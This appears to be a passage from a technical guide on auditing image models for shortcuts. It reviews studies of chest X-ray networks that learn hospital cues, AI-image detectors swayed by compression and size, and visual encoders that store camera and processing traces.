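Their network, trained on scans from both places, reached 0.931 on new scans from those places and 0.815 on scans from the third institution, in Indiana. Other networks, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, were correct for more than 99.9% of scans, so the pixels contained enough information to identify the hospital.

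A network's accuracy can drop at a new hospital for several reasons, and the most convincing part of the study isolates one of them, the association between hospital and disease. The researchers drew samples in which the two original hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or rates that differed tenfold. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the original hospitals. With the tenfold difference, it scored higher on scans from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Only the association had changed, so it must have produced the extra accuracy.

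The same problem arose on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, because researchers often took positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on data combined in this way. The networks did very well on new scans from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Networks trained on a second dataset, with scans from a single region, also did well on their own data and poorly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected this dataset to cause less trouble.

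Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar sources with a richer set of scans. They attribute it to features such as differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning. Neither study's drop in accuracy proves this by itself, because new hospitals also have different patients, but a table of sources would have given reason to suspect it before anyone trained a network.

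Sometimes the table would have been enough to reject the dataset. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), a study from Lombardy, points out that for scans without COVID-19, most published models used a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were mostly adults, so a network could have separated the two groups by the size and shape of the ribs.

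Acquisition settings can also differ between demographic groups. Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do by eye. In 2024, William Lotter used two large public datasets to study how these predictions depend on how each X-ray was taken and processed, including the angle of view. These factors influenced the predictions, partly because hospitals had X-rayed different racial groups differently. Correcting for these factors, without using patients' race, reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease more often in underserved patients. Lotter doesn't claim that they fully explain how the networks predict race.

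Inspecting heatmaps before adopting a model, as hospitals increasingly do, can't replace an audit of sources. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) compared 1,528 maps from integrated gradients with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Even for correct predictions, the score for the share of attribution inside the boxes was only 0.153 at most. When the models named the wrong disease, the maps still highlighted real abnormalities more than an even spread of attribution would, so a reviewer would have had no reason to doubt the diagnosis. All the scans came from one public dataset, so the study could not test whether a map would reveal that a model relied on which hospital a scan came from.

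## Changing compression and size to see whether the output follows

When an audit finds that the classes differ in compression or size, the next step is to test the detector by changing one processing step, while keeping the content of each picture the same, and checking whether the score changes.

To test JPEG compression, the tester starts with pictures that have never been compressed and saves a copy of each at several qualities, such as 100, 90 and so on down to 10. Each copy should be made from the original rather than the previous copy, so that losses don't accumulate. The picture size, compression program and chroma subsampling should stay the same. The tester then runs the detector on every copy and averages the scores at each quality separately for photographs and generated pictures, because a single accuracy figure wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

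### Compression may only have destroyed the evidence

Grommelt and colleagues tested detectors trained on GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the generated pictures are PNGs. They trained one ResNet50 network per generator and tested each on all the generators, compressing the test pictures by increasing amounts. At quality 95, where few people would notice the loss, average accuracy was 53.9%. At quality 80 it was 50.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three detectors trained on 512-pixel generators averaged about 72% on the original files.

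Almost all the errors were generated pictures that the detectors labelled as real. About half of the test pictures were photographs, so an accuracy of 53.9% means that the detectors identified only about 8% of the generated pictures.

Compression also removes fine detail, which may have contained the generator's traces. If it did, even a detector that had learned nothing about JPEG would miss these pictures, so the misses don't show that the detectors had learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of a photograph.

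Grommelt and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations using PNG photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection. No generator made these photographs, so they contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. The table shows how often the detector trained on Midjourney pictures correctly classified them as real.

| | PNG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 70 | Quality 60 |
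|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs called real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

If compression had only destroyed evidence of generation, it should not have made photographs look more real to the detector. The photographs were also 1024 by 1024 pixels, the same size as Midjourney's pictures, so the detector couldn't have told them apart by size.

The control also shows that compression wasn't the detector's only cue. The uncompressed photographs had the format and size of the generated class, yet the detector classified four fifths of them as real. Compression still changed the detector's scores for real photographs, but the control doesn't show which effect of compression matters. The detector may respond to the grid that JPEG leaves, or it may treat very fine detail as a sign of generation, even in a photograph. Testing slightly blurred PNG copies would help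 distinguish these explanations, because blurring removes detail without adding a grid.

### Photographs the same size as the generated pictures

Grommelt and colleagues tested for size differently. They measured the accuracy of four detectors, one for each size of generated picture in GenImage, on held-out ImageNet photographs of many sizes. If a detector relies partly on size, it should make more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures it was trained on.

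The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel pictures recognised most photographs but had trouble with very small ones, with one side between 100 and 150 pixels. The detector trained on ADM's 256-pixel pictures had trouble with photographs around that size and slightly larger, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend. Stable Diffusion's pictures measure 512 pixels, close to the size of most ImageNet photographs, so size would have been of little use for telling them apart in training.

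Grommelt and colleagues could not run this test on the original detectors, because every ImageNet photograph is a JPEG and those detectors classified nearly all of them as real at every size. The size effect appeared only in detectors they had trained on images with a single JPEG quality. A strong cue such as compression can hide a weaker one such as size, so finding no effect of size is weak evidence that a detector ignores it unless the tester has controlled for compression.

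This test is less well controlled than the one with the FFHQ faces because it compares different photographs. Small ImageNet pictures may differ from large ones in subject or sharpness, and some size ranges contained very few pictures. But the difficult sizes changed with the generator, whereas all the detectors should have done worse on small photographs if those were simply harder. A stricter version would shrink the same large photographs to 128, 256, 512 and 1024 pixels and score every copy.

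### Measuring the shift in the score

Accuracy registers only the pictures that cross the line between the two verdicts. A photograph whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.45 still counts as correct. Ricker and colleagues therefore measure the scores directly. With $C(x)$ for the detector's score for picture $x$, and $T_l(x)$ for the picture after a transformation at level $l$, such as JPEG at quality 80, the score shift is

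$$\Delta_l(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x)$$

A positive shift is a move towards "generated", and a negative one is a move towards "real". The mean score shift is the average over a set of pictures $X$:

$$\overline{\Delta}_l(X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Delta_l(x)$$

Aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) then averages over all the levels $L$. There is one version for a single class and another that combines the photographs $X_R$ and the generated pictures $X_F$:

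$$\text{ATS}(X)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\overline{\Delta}_l(X),\qquad \text{ATS}(X_R,X_F)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left|\overline{\Delta}_l(X_R)+\overline{\Delta}_l(X_F)\right|$$

The combined version runs from 0 to 2. Adding the two shifts is meant to separate bias from a lack of robustness. A detector lacks robustness if a transformation makes it less accurate, and very strong compression may leave too little evidence for any detector. In that case, Ricker and colleagues expect the scores of photographs to rise towards 0.5 and those of generated pictures to fall towards it by a similar amount, so that the shifts cancel. Bias comes from an accidental difference between the two classes in the training data and pushes scores towards one verdict, so the shifts don't cancel.

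### Three detectors with known biases

To check the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained three small detectors on CLIP embeddings of 800 photographs and 800 matching pictures from the generator FLUX. The detectors differed only in the compression of their training pictures.

| Photographs in training | Generated pictures in training | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated | ATS, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
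| Random JPEG quality | Random JPEG quality | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Quality 80 | Uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Uncompressed | Quality 80 | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The measure detects the planted bias and its direction. When only the photographs in the training set had been compressed, compressing an image of either class pushed the output towards "real". When only the generated pictures had been compressed, it pushed the output towards "generated".

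For the two biased detectors, the combined value is the absolute value of the sum of the class values, apart from rounding. For the balanced detector, that sum is 0.077 − 0.030 = 0.047, but the combined value is 0.053 because the formula takes the absolute value at each quality before averaging. If the two shifts add up to 0.3 at one quality and −0.1 at another, the plain average is 0.1, but the average of the absolute values is 0.2. The balanced detector's shifts must therefore have added up to a negative number for at least one quality. Without the absolute value, a detector whose output shifted towards "generated" at one quality and "real" at another could still score 0.

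Ricker and colleagues also measured accuracy for every combination of compression qualities, for example photographs at 90 and generated pictures at 30. When both classes had the same quality, as in an ordinary robustness test, the two biased detectors performed similarly, although their biases are opposite. Their accuracy varied strongly when the qualities differed, as they often do on the internet.

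### When lost evidence looks like bias

When compression removes evidence, the shifts cancel only if the original scores are equally far from 0.5. Suppose photographs average 0.40 and generated pictures 0.95, and compression removes all the evidence, so both move to 0.50. The shifts are +0.10 and −0.45, which add up to −0.35. By Ricker and colleagues' rule, this detector is biased towards "real", even though compression has only removed information and the photographs have moved towards "generated".

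In general, if photographs start at $r$ and generated pictures at $f$, a complete loss of evidence gives a sum of

$$(0.5-r)+(0.5-f)=1-(r+f)$$

Something close to this happened with the detector UnivFD. Its average scores on the original files were 0.07 for photographs and 0.34 for generated pictures, so it already missed most of the generated ones. At JPEG quality 10, the averages rose to 0.45 and 0.48. These shifts add up to 0.52, close to the 0.59 that a complete loss of evidence would give. This quality level accounts for about a third of UnivFD's combined JPEG score, which averages over ten levels.

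Grommelt and colleagues' control resolves such cases by compressing uncompressed photographs. If a detector treats compression as a sign of a photograph, their scores should fall, and a loss of generator traces can't explain the fall because photographs have none. In the invented example, the photographs' scores rise, so there is no evidence of a bias towards "real".

A suspected bias towards "generated" needs the opposite check, using generated pictures. Photographs may contain camera noise that compression destroys, so a rise in their scores could come from either the bias or the lost noise. Generated pictures have no camera noise to lose, and if a detector already scores them above 0.5, losing evidence should not raise their scores further. The simplest warning sign is therefore that both classes' scores move in the same direction and at least one moves further from 0.5.

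The mean score shift can be 0 even when the detector depends heavily on compression, for example if half of the photographs gain 0.4 and the other half lose 0.4. Reporting the mean absolute shift as well would reveal this. The same change in log-odds also moves a score less when the score is near 0 or 1. A change that takes a score from 0.50 to 0.12 takes a score of 0.02 only to 0.003, so a tester with access to the detector's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, should record that too.

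### Six published detectors under JPEG compression

Ricker and colleagues applied their measure to six existing detectors. Their main test uses RAISE-1k, a thousand photographs that were never compressed, and an extended version of Synthbuster, whose generated pictures have matching subjects. The photographs can therefore serve as the control. The table gives the average scores before any compression and the ATS for JPEG.

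| | Original score, photographs | Original score, generated | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated | ATS, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| RINE | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| AIDE | 0.64 | 0.80 | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| SPAI | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| B-Free | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |

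AIDE relies on compression. It was the only detector whose average scores moved in the same direction for both classes. Its average score for photographs fell from 0.64 to about 0.09, which a loss of generator traces can't explain. A complete loss of evidence would also give AIDE a combined score of only about 0.44, less than half the actual figure.

The direction fits AIDE's training data, which paired ImageNet photographs with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In GenImage's version of this pairing, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated pictures are PNGs. Ricker and colleagues suggest a different reason, that AIDE analyses fine, high-frequency detail, which JPEG alters. The two explanations are compatible, since a detector that analyses fine detail can readily learn a difference in compression.

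AIDE's output depended mostly on whether the file had been compressed, but accuracy alone would have hidden this, because both accuracy and AUROC rose slightly under compression. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, the average score is about the share of pictures that AIDE labels as generated. By this rough estimate, AIDE correctly classified 36% of the photographs and 80% of the generated pictures before compression, or 58% on average. After compression, it correctly classified 91% of the photographs but only 27% of the generated pictures, or 59% on average.

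The other five detectors are harder to judge. Their values rose for photographs and fell for generated pictures, which also happens when evidence disappears. RINE's class values cancel almost exactly, but its combined score is 0.150 because the direction of the shift changes with quality. The shifts add up to −0.25 at quality 90 and +0.18 at quality 10. (The combined scores are also averages over the generators, so opposite shifts for different generators don't cancel either.) At quality 90, RINE's values did not change for photographs and fell by 0.25 for generated pictures. This could be a bias towards "real" or the loss of the traces that RINE looks for.

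Ricker and colleagues describe SPAI, like AIDE, as drifting towards "real" under JPEG compression, but their figures only partly support this. At quality 10, SPAI's average scores fell to 0.00 for photographs and 0.05 for generated pictures. But over all qualities, its scores for photographs moved slightly towards "generated".

B-Free had the lowest combined score. *A Bias Free Training Paradigm for More General AI generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, 2025) describes training it on photographs and generated reconstructions of the same photographs, which reduces the chance of accidental differences between the classes. B-Free was less stable on a second pair of datasets, CLIC2020 and SynthCLIC, where the generated pictures averaged only 0.50 before compression.

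These estimates need a fair number of pictures. With 50 photographs, SPAI's class value was 0.209 (95% confidence interval 0.133 to 0.289). With all 1,000 photographs, it was 0.099, which is outside that interval. Estimates from 500 pictures were generally close to the final ones.

### WebP, resizing, rotation and greyscale

A detector that works with one kind of compression may fail with another. WebP, a compressed format common on websites, affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did. When Ricker and colleagues saved the photographs as WebP at quality 90, DRCT's average score for them rose from 0.35 to 0.83. Its score for generated pictures also rose, from 0.84 to 0.96, so lost evidence is unlikely to explain the change. By contrast, SPAI's score for generated pictures fell from 0.87 to 0.44 at quality 80.

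Ricker and colleagues suspect that the detectors had never encountered WebP in training. If so, DRCT could not have learned there to associate WebP with generated images. The measure shows that a transformation shifts the scores, but not why. An audit of the training data is still needed before the shift can be called a shortcut.

Enlarging pictures raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI. SPAI's average for photographs went from 0.12 to 0.65 when their width and height doubled. AIDE's scores rose and fell as the enlargement factor increased. Its average for the generated pictures in SynthCLIC was 0.86 at their original size, 0.44 at 1.3 times, 0.85 at 1.5 times and 0.49 at 1.6 times. Someone who had tried only 1.5 would have concluded that enlargement makes no difference. Ricker and colleagues think that AIDE may not have been trained on resized pictures. Interpolation also leaves a different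 pattern for each ratio, which could explain why neighbouring factors gave such different results.

Shrinking pictures lowered the scores of UnivFD and SPAI. B-Free's average score for SynthCLIC's generated pictures also fell, from 0.50 to 0.17 at half size. The trends were similar with bilinear and bicubic interpolation, although bicubic tended to produce larger shifts.

Even preparing the test data can change the result. The main test uses copies of RAISE-1k that Guillaro's group had shrunk, because the originals are much larger than the generated pictures. UnivFD's average score was 0.07 for the shrunken photographs and 0.34 for the generated pictures. For the full-size photographs, the average was 0.33, so its scores barely separated the two classes.

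Many detectors built on CLIP crop a small square from the middle of the picture, so resizing the picture also changes how much of the scene they receive. The tester should check that the crop shows the same part of the scene before attributing a change in the output to interpolation.

Rotation affected all six detectors. At 90 degrees, UnivFD's average for photographs rose from 0.07 to 0.46. A quarter turn only rearranges the pixels, without interpolation, so it destroys no evidence. But it lays the scene on its side, which may affect an encoder such as CLIP. Lorch and Böhme had attributed the effect of rotation to patterns in generated pictures that differ between the horizontal and vertical directions. But Ricker and colleagues found that rotation affected photographs slightly more, with an average ATS of 0.162, against 0.13 for generated pictures.

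Removing the colour made every detector except B-Free noticeably less accurate, but most showed no strong bias. RINE and SPAI, however, tended to classify grey generated pictures as real. SPAI's average score was 0.00 for both real and generated grey pictures, possibly because its training photographs included black-and-white ones.

### Why content needs a different test

This method requires a transformation that changes one property and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Compression and resizing come close, because a program can apply them to any file at a chosen strength. But nobody can change a photograph's content, for example from a dog to a church, and keep everything else the same, so there is no original score to subtract. Generative editing tools could replace the dog, but they leave traces of their own. Ricker and colleagues therefore exclude content biases from their framework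 and leave measuring them to future work.

To test whether a detector treats certain subjects as signs that an image was generated, the best available method is to compare separate sets of photographs matched for format, size and compression. This comparison has the same weakness as Grommelt and colleagues' size test, because the sets may differ in ways that nobody thought to match.

### Compression that redraws the picture

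JPEG and WebP compress images by fixed rules, while JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, stores the compact code of a neural autoencoder. Its decoder enlarges this code to full size, as image generators do, and the enlargement leaves regular peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum similar to those in generated images.

In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) tested nine detectors on the datasets the detectors' developers had used. They compressed the pictures at rates from 0.12 to 2 bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture normally takes 24, so the lowest rate makes a file about 200 times smaller. The pictures still looked good. Even at the lowest rate, they averaged 0.97 on a standard measure of similarity to the original, where 1 is identical.

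All nine detectors raised more false alarms at that compression rate. Four of them labelled at least 96% of the photographs as generated, compared with between 0% and 16% before. They also missed fewer generated pictures, but only because they flagged almost everything. Most detectors recovered at milder compression, though one still flagged 97% of photographs at 1 bit per pixel.

Ordinary JPEG had mostly the opposite effect on the same detectors. They raised about as many false alarms as before, or fewer, and missed more generated pictures. The detector that flagged 97% of photographs after mild JPEG AI compression missed 95% of generated pictures after ordinary JPEG at quality 95. One detector was an exception, raising somewhat more false alarms and missing fewer generated pictures after strong JPEG compression. The claim that a detector relies on compression is therefore too vague to test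 unless the format is specified.

The detectors probably respond to traces that generators and JPEG AI's decoder have in common. Lost evidence can't explain the JPEG AI results, because photographs contain no generator traces to lose, and the four detectors became confidently wrong about them rather than unsure. A difference in compression between the training classes can't explain the results either, since none of the nine detectors had learned from JPEG AI files. According to the paper's supplement, Cannas (2025), one detector, NPR, is built to find relationships between neighbouring pixels left by a network's enlargement step. An explanation that NPR finds "traces of AI generation" would fail this test, but one that it finds "traces of enlargement by a neural network" could pass.

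Cannas and colleagues then retrained one of the four detectors with JPEG AI compression applied to a fifth of its training pictures. False alarms fell from 96% to 65% at the lowest bit rate and from 32% to 16% at 1 bit per pixel. On pictures in their original format, the retrained detector missed 19% of the generated ones, up from 15%.

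## Finding out whether an encoder stores compression and camera settings, and whether they matter

Many image models consist of a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed during training. If the encoder's embeddings already separate heavily compressed pictures from lightly compressed ones, the classifier can learn to use that difference as a shortcut with very little training. Ricker and colleagues' two biased detectors, for example, learned opposite shortcuts from the same CLIP embeddings.

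A score shift describes only one finished detector. To learn about the encoder, a tester can use a probe to check whether the embeddings contain information about compression, then test whether that information interferes with recognising what the picture shows.

### Probing for compression

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on 47 encoders. Eleven were supervised, meaning they had learned to classify ImageNet pictures from their labels. Twelve were self-supervised and had learned without labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same picture. The other 24 were contrastive vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions.

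A probe for compression can succeed by recognising what a picture shows. If most of the dog pictures had quality 75, for example, the probe could predict that setting by recognising dogs. Ramos and colleagues gave each training picture a setting at random, so that its content carried no information about the setting. They then tested the probe on pictures processed with every setting in turn.

| Processing | Settings | Accuracy by chance |
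|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Half, original or double width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four methods, for size changes of up to 20% | 25% |

On ImageNet pictures, contrastive vision-language models reached more than 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. The best encoder for all four kinds of processing was a vision-language model with a ConvNeXt architecture. Supervised ConvNeXt models also did well, despite learning only from class labels. Self-supervised models generally did worst. There were exceptions within the groups, such as SigLIP, which stores less about compression than other vision-language models.

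Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best encoders were still well above chance.

### Probing for camera settings

Researchers can't randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with the settings recorded in their Exif tags. The content of these photographs can reveal the settings. In an online summary of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos gives the example of night photographs. If people often take them at a high ISO, which makes the sensor more sensitive to light, a probe for ISO may only be distinguishing night from day.

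The researchers limited how many pictures each photographer could contribute and kept photographers in the training set out of the test set. They also covered the central 95% of each picture, which leaves a frame only a few pixels wide at the sizes most encoders use. ImageNet classification failed at this level of masking, but every vision-language model still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11.1% by chance. No self-supervised model passed 30%, but some did best on other settings.

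These figures come from a corrected version of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. The conference version used a 90% mask and reported a much sharper contrast, in which the self-supervised models recovered little about the camera. The corrected version resizes and crops images the same way for all the encoders, and applies the mask after the crop. It does not report how much the old procedure affected the results, but a difference in cropping could have looked like a difference in what the encoders had learned. For example, if one encoder's preprocessing shrinks a square picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, a mask over 90% of the area is 243 pixels wide and covers the whole crop. Shrinking the picture straight to 224 pixels for another encoder leaves a visible border around the mask.

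Masking doesn't remove all content either. The frame of a night photograph is still dark, which alone could help a probe predict ISO or exposure. The compression results are more reliable because the researchers assigned the compression settings themselves.

### Whether a matching setting changes the nearest neighbours

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that anything uses it. To test for use, Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours, giving each picture the most common label among the $k$ labelled pictures with the most similar embeddings. They used $k=10$ for ImageNet and $k=1$ for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

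They then changed which labelled pictures had the same processing as the query, the picture to classify. "Positives" are the labelled pictures of the query's class, and "negatives" are all the others. As an invented example, suppose the query is a dog at quality 75, the negatives are wolves, and a matching quality adds 0.10 to the similarity of two embeddings. (Real embeddings are less tidy.)

| | All-same | All-different | Positives-same | Negatives-same |
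|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the dogs | 75 | 95 | 75 | 95 |
| Quality of the wolves | 75 | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Similarity of dog A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of wolf A | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Similarity of dog B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of wolf B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of dog C | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Dogs among the three nearest | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

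With $k=3$, the classifier predicts "dog" in every arrangement except negatives-same, where two wolves with matching compression rank above the dogs. The all-different arrangement is the usual robustness test, in which the test pictures are processed differently from the training pictures. It doesn't reveal the effect here because every candidate's score drops by the same 0.10.

The real results follow this pattern. For one query in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, four of the ten nearest pictures had the right class when all the pictures had the same compression. This rose to eight when only the positives matched the query's compression, and fell to two when only the negatives did. The encoder, a vision-language ConvNeXt, was one of the most affected. Across all test pictures, accuracy was typically only slightly lower in the all-different arrangement than in the all-same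 baseline, but the other two arrangements changed it significantly for some encoders and kinds of processing. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language models were the most sensitive and self-supervised models the least.

The distraction gap summarises the effect in one number:

$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{positives-same}}-A_{\text{negatives-same}}\right|$$

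where $A$ is the accuracy in each arrangement. Stojnić and colleagues report gaps for a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, which recognises 78.2% of unaltered test pictures. The gap was 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. A probe on the same network identified the compression setting 37.3% of the time and the size setting 63.4% of the time, so there was a good deal of information in the embeddings but only a modest effect on recognition.

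Lost detail can't explain the gap, because the researchers average over every combination of settings. The query, the positives and the negatives therefore each have low quality equally often in both arrangements, which differ only in how the settings are matched.

The interpolation results show why a tester needs both experiments. The best encoders stored enough information to identify the interpolation method well above chance, but matching it mostly had no significant effect on recognition. Someone who ran only the probe would have counted interpolation as a possible threat, just like resizing.

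The evidence that compression and camera settings affect predictions applies to nearest-neighbour classification, where every difference between two embeddings counts towards their distance. A trained classifier can instead learn to give compression no weight or a lot of weight. The positives-same and negatives-same arrangements are also extreme, since they need a different set of labelled pictures for each query. A large gap between them is therefore a warning about the encoder, but a tester still has to measure score shifts in the finished model.

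### The same scene from two cameras

Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, a dataset of 730 pairs of photographs in which camera type is independent of content. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, without flash.

The encoder is given a query photograph and has to find its twin, which always comes from the other type of camera, in a collection of pictures. In one version of the test, the rest of the collection comes from the twin's type of camera, so no picture has the advantage of matching the query's camera type. In the other version, the rest comes from the query's type of camera, so every wrong answer has that advantage and the right answer doesn't.

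All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong answers matched. One encoder found the twin almost every time in the easier version but less than 85% of the time in the harder one. The vision-language models again had the largest drops. Stojnić and colleagues report a gap of 3.5 percentage points for the ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet.

The pairs show the same scene, so they are better evidence than the Flickr photographs that the camera itself has an effect. They don't identify which property of the camera is responsible, because old cameras and smartphones differ in lens, sensor, sharpening, colour and compression, and any of these could bring two pictures from the same type of camera closer together.

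### Tying compression to the classes during training

Ramos and colleagues suspected that vision-language models store so much about processing because their training lacks strong random changes to the pictures. Largely the same researchers then proposed another cause, that processing is associated with content in the training data, so an encoder that learns from labels or captions can use processing as a shortcut.

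In Stojnić and colleagues' comparison of released models, networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet-1k. This fits their explanation, because compression is more strongly associated with class in ImageNet-21k. But ImageNet-21k also has far more pictures and classes, and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

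They therefore trained a ResNet50 on each of their altered versions of ImageNet-1k. In each version, a share $p$ of every class's pictures has that class's own compression setting, and the rest have random settings. The 22 settings combine eleven quality levels, from 75 to 95, with full or reduced colour resolution, and few people would notice the difference between them.

When $p$ was 0, the probe for compression did little better than chance. Its accuracy and the distraction gap both rose as $p$ increased. The network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed when the association was weak, but dropped significantly when it was strong. When the test pictures had the same association between class and compression as the training pictures, the network's accuracy rose with $p$, which is the clearest evidence that it had learned a shortcut. At $p=100\%$, each setting belongs to about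 45 classes, so recognising the setting rules out more than 95% of the possible answers.

Two sizes of vision transformer showed the same trend, as did a ResNet50 trained on pictures whose size, rather than compression, depended on the class. The effect was stronger when every picture in some classes had its class's setting than when only some pictures in every class did. An audit should therefore check classes individually for unusual compression, because an average over the whole dataset can hide it.

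### Sensitivity spreads to other traces

The main experiment tied only compression to the classes, but the probes also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to rely on low-level traces in general.

Probes on successive blocks of layers support this. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about compression was easiest to read in the middle layers and harder to read in deeper ones, possibly because the network had learned to discard it. In the network trained with a strong association between compression and class, the information became easier to read towards the output. Information about resizing followed a similar pattern, although size had never been tied to the classes.

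Compression may be a simpler explanation for part of the spread. Manufacturers compress their pictures differently, and resizing changes the spacing of the JPEG grid, so an encoder that registers compression in more detail may also get clues about the manufacturer and the resizing. Aperture is harder to explain this way. Either way, testing an encoder only for the trace that an audit found would underestimate the problem.

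Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. Compression therefore had no association with the classes, yet the network was about as sensitive to it as one trained on photographs. The probe identified the compression setting 29.9% of the time, and the distraction gap was 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. These results are difficult to interpret, but the researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from the photographs it was trained on, along with the association between those traces and content.

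Another possibility is that a network has no reason to learn to ignore differences in compression if all its training pictures have the same compression. The version of ImageNet with $p$ at 0 did provide a reason, because every class had a mixture of settings, and its probe result was close to chance. Taking photographs that were never compressed, saving them all at one quality and then training on them would help to separate these explanations.

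### Camera settings and captions

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether captions have the same effect as class labels, using the LAION pictures whose captions they had grouped into topics. Their baseline was the random sample, which had a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. They drew two more subsets of the same size. In one, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. In the other, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. They then trained a ResNet50 on each subset with CLIP's method.

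The subset with the strongest association always produced the largest distraction gaps, and the one with the weakest tended to produce the smallest. Two other architectures gave consistent results. Probe accuracy didn't clearly follow the strength of the association. Stojnić and colleagues treat the distraction gap as the important measure because it shows interference with recognition.

That is reasonable if the question is whether the association does harm, but it is weaker evidence that these encoders stored more about the camera. The network trained on the strongest association was also the worst at recognising content, and worse recognition can widen the gap by itself. In the dogs and wolves example, a matching setting adds 0.10. If the encoder separated dogs from wolves less well, the same 0.10 would let more wolves overtake dogs, even if the encoder stored no more about compression.

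### Whether this is why encoders detect generated pictures

Detectors need faint, low-level traces, so keeping those traces may make an encoder both good at detection and vulnerable to differences in compression. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with their retrained networks, using each picture's single nearest neighbour in embedding space to classify it as real or generated. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with a strong association between compression and class did noticeably better.

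This experiment follows the method of Utkarsh Ojha's group and lists the same generators as that group's benchmark. If the files are also the same, they probably have the imbalance in format and size that Grommelt and colleagues found in Ojha's dataset. An encoder more sensitive to compression and resizing would then score higher without being any better at recognising traces of generation.

The study's abstract says that sensitivity "partly explains" why some encoders detect generated pictures well, while its conclusion calls their success "a direct consequence" of it. Results from other encoders fit the weaker claim better. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each of several frozen encoders and tested it on GenImage and four sets of web pictures. UnivFD, which uses CLIP, averaged 81.7% on GenImage and 61.7% on the web pictures. DINOv2,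 a self-supervised encoder that stores much less about compression, averaged 85.2% and 63.6%. If sensitivity were the main reason for success, CLIP should have clearly outperformed DINOv2.

The newer DINOv3 reached 96.4% and 94.0%. Zhou, He and colleagues attribute such improvements to generated pictures in the web data used to train recent encoders. They did not run a controlled pretraining experiment, and newer encoders differ from older ones in other ways too.

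In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) studied what evidence such detectors use. They trained on a version of GenImage designed to remove differences in compression and size between real and generated images. Their detector with the largest DINOv3 encoder had an average AUROC of 0.988 across ten generators, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable when they resized the test images or compressed them to quality 55. When they passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the share that the detector correctly classified as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%. The detector in Nebioglu and colleagues' autoencoder experiment flagged most photographs as generated, so the two detectors must depend on different traces.

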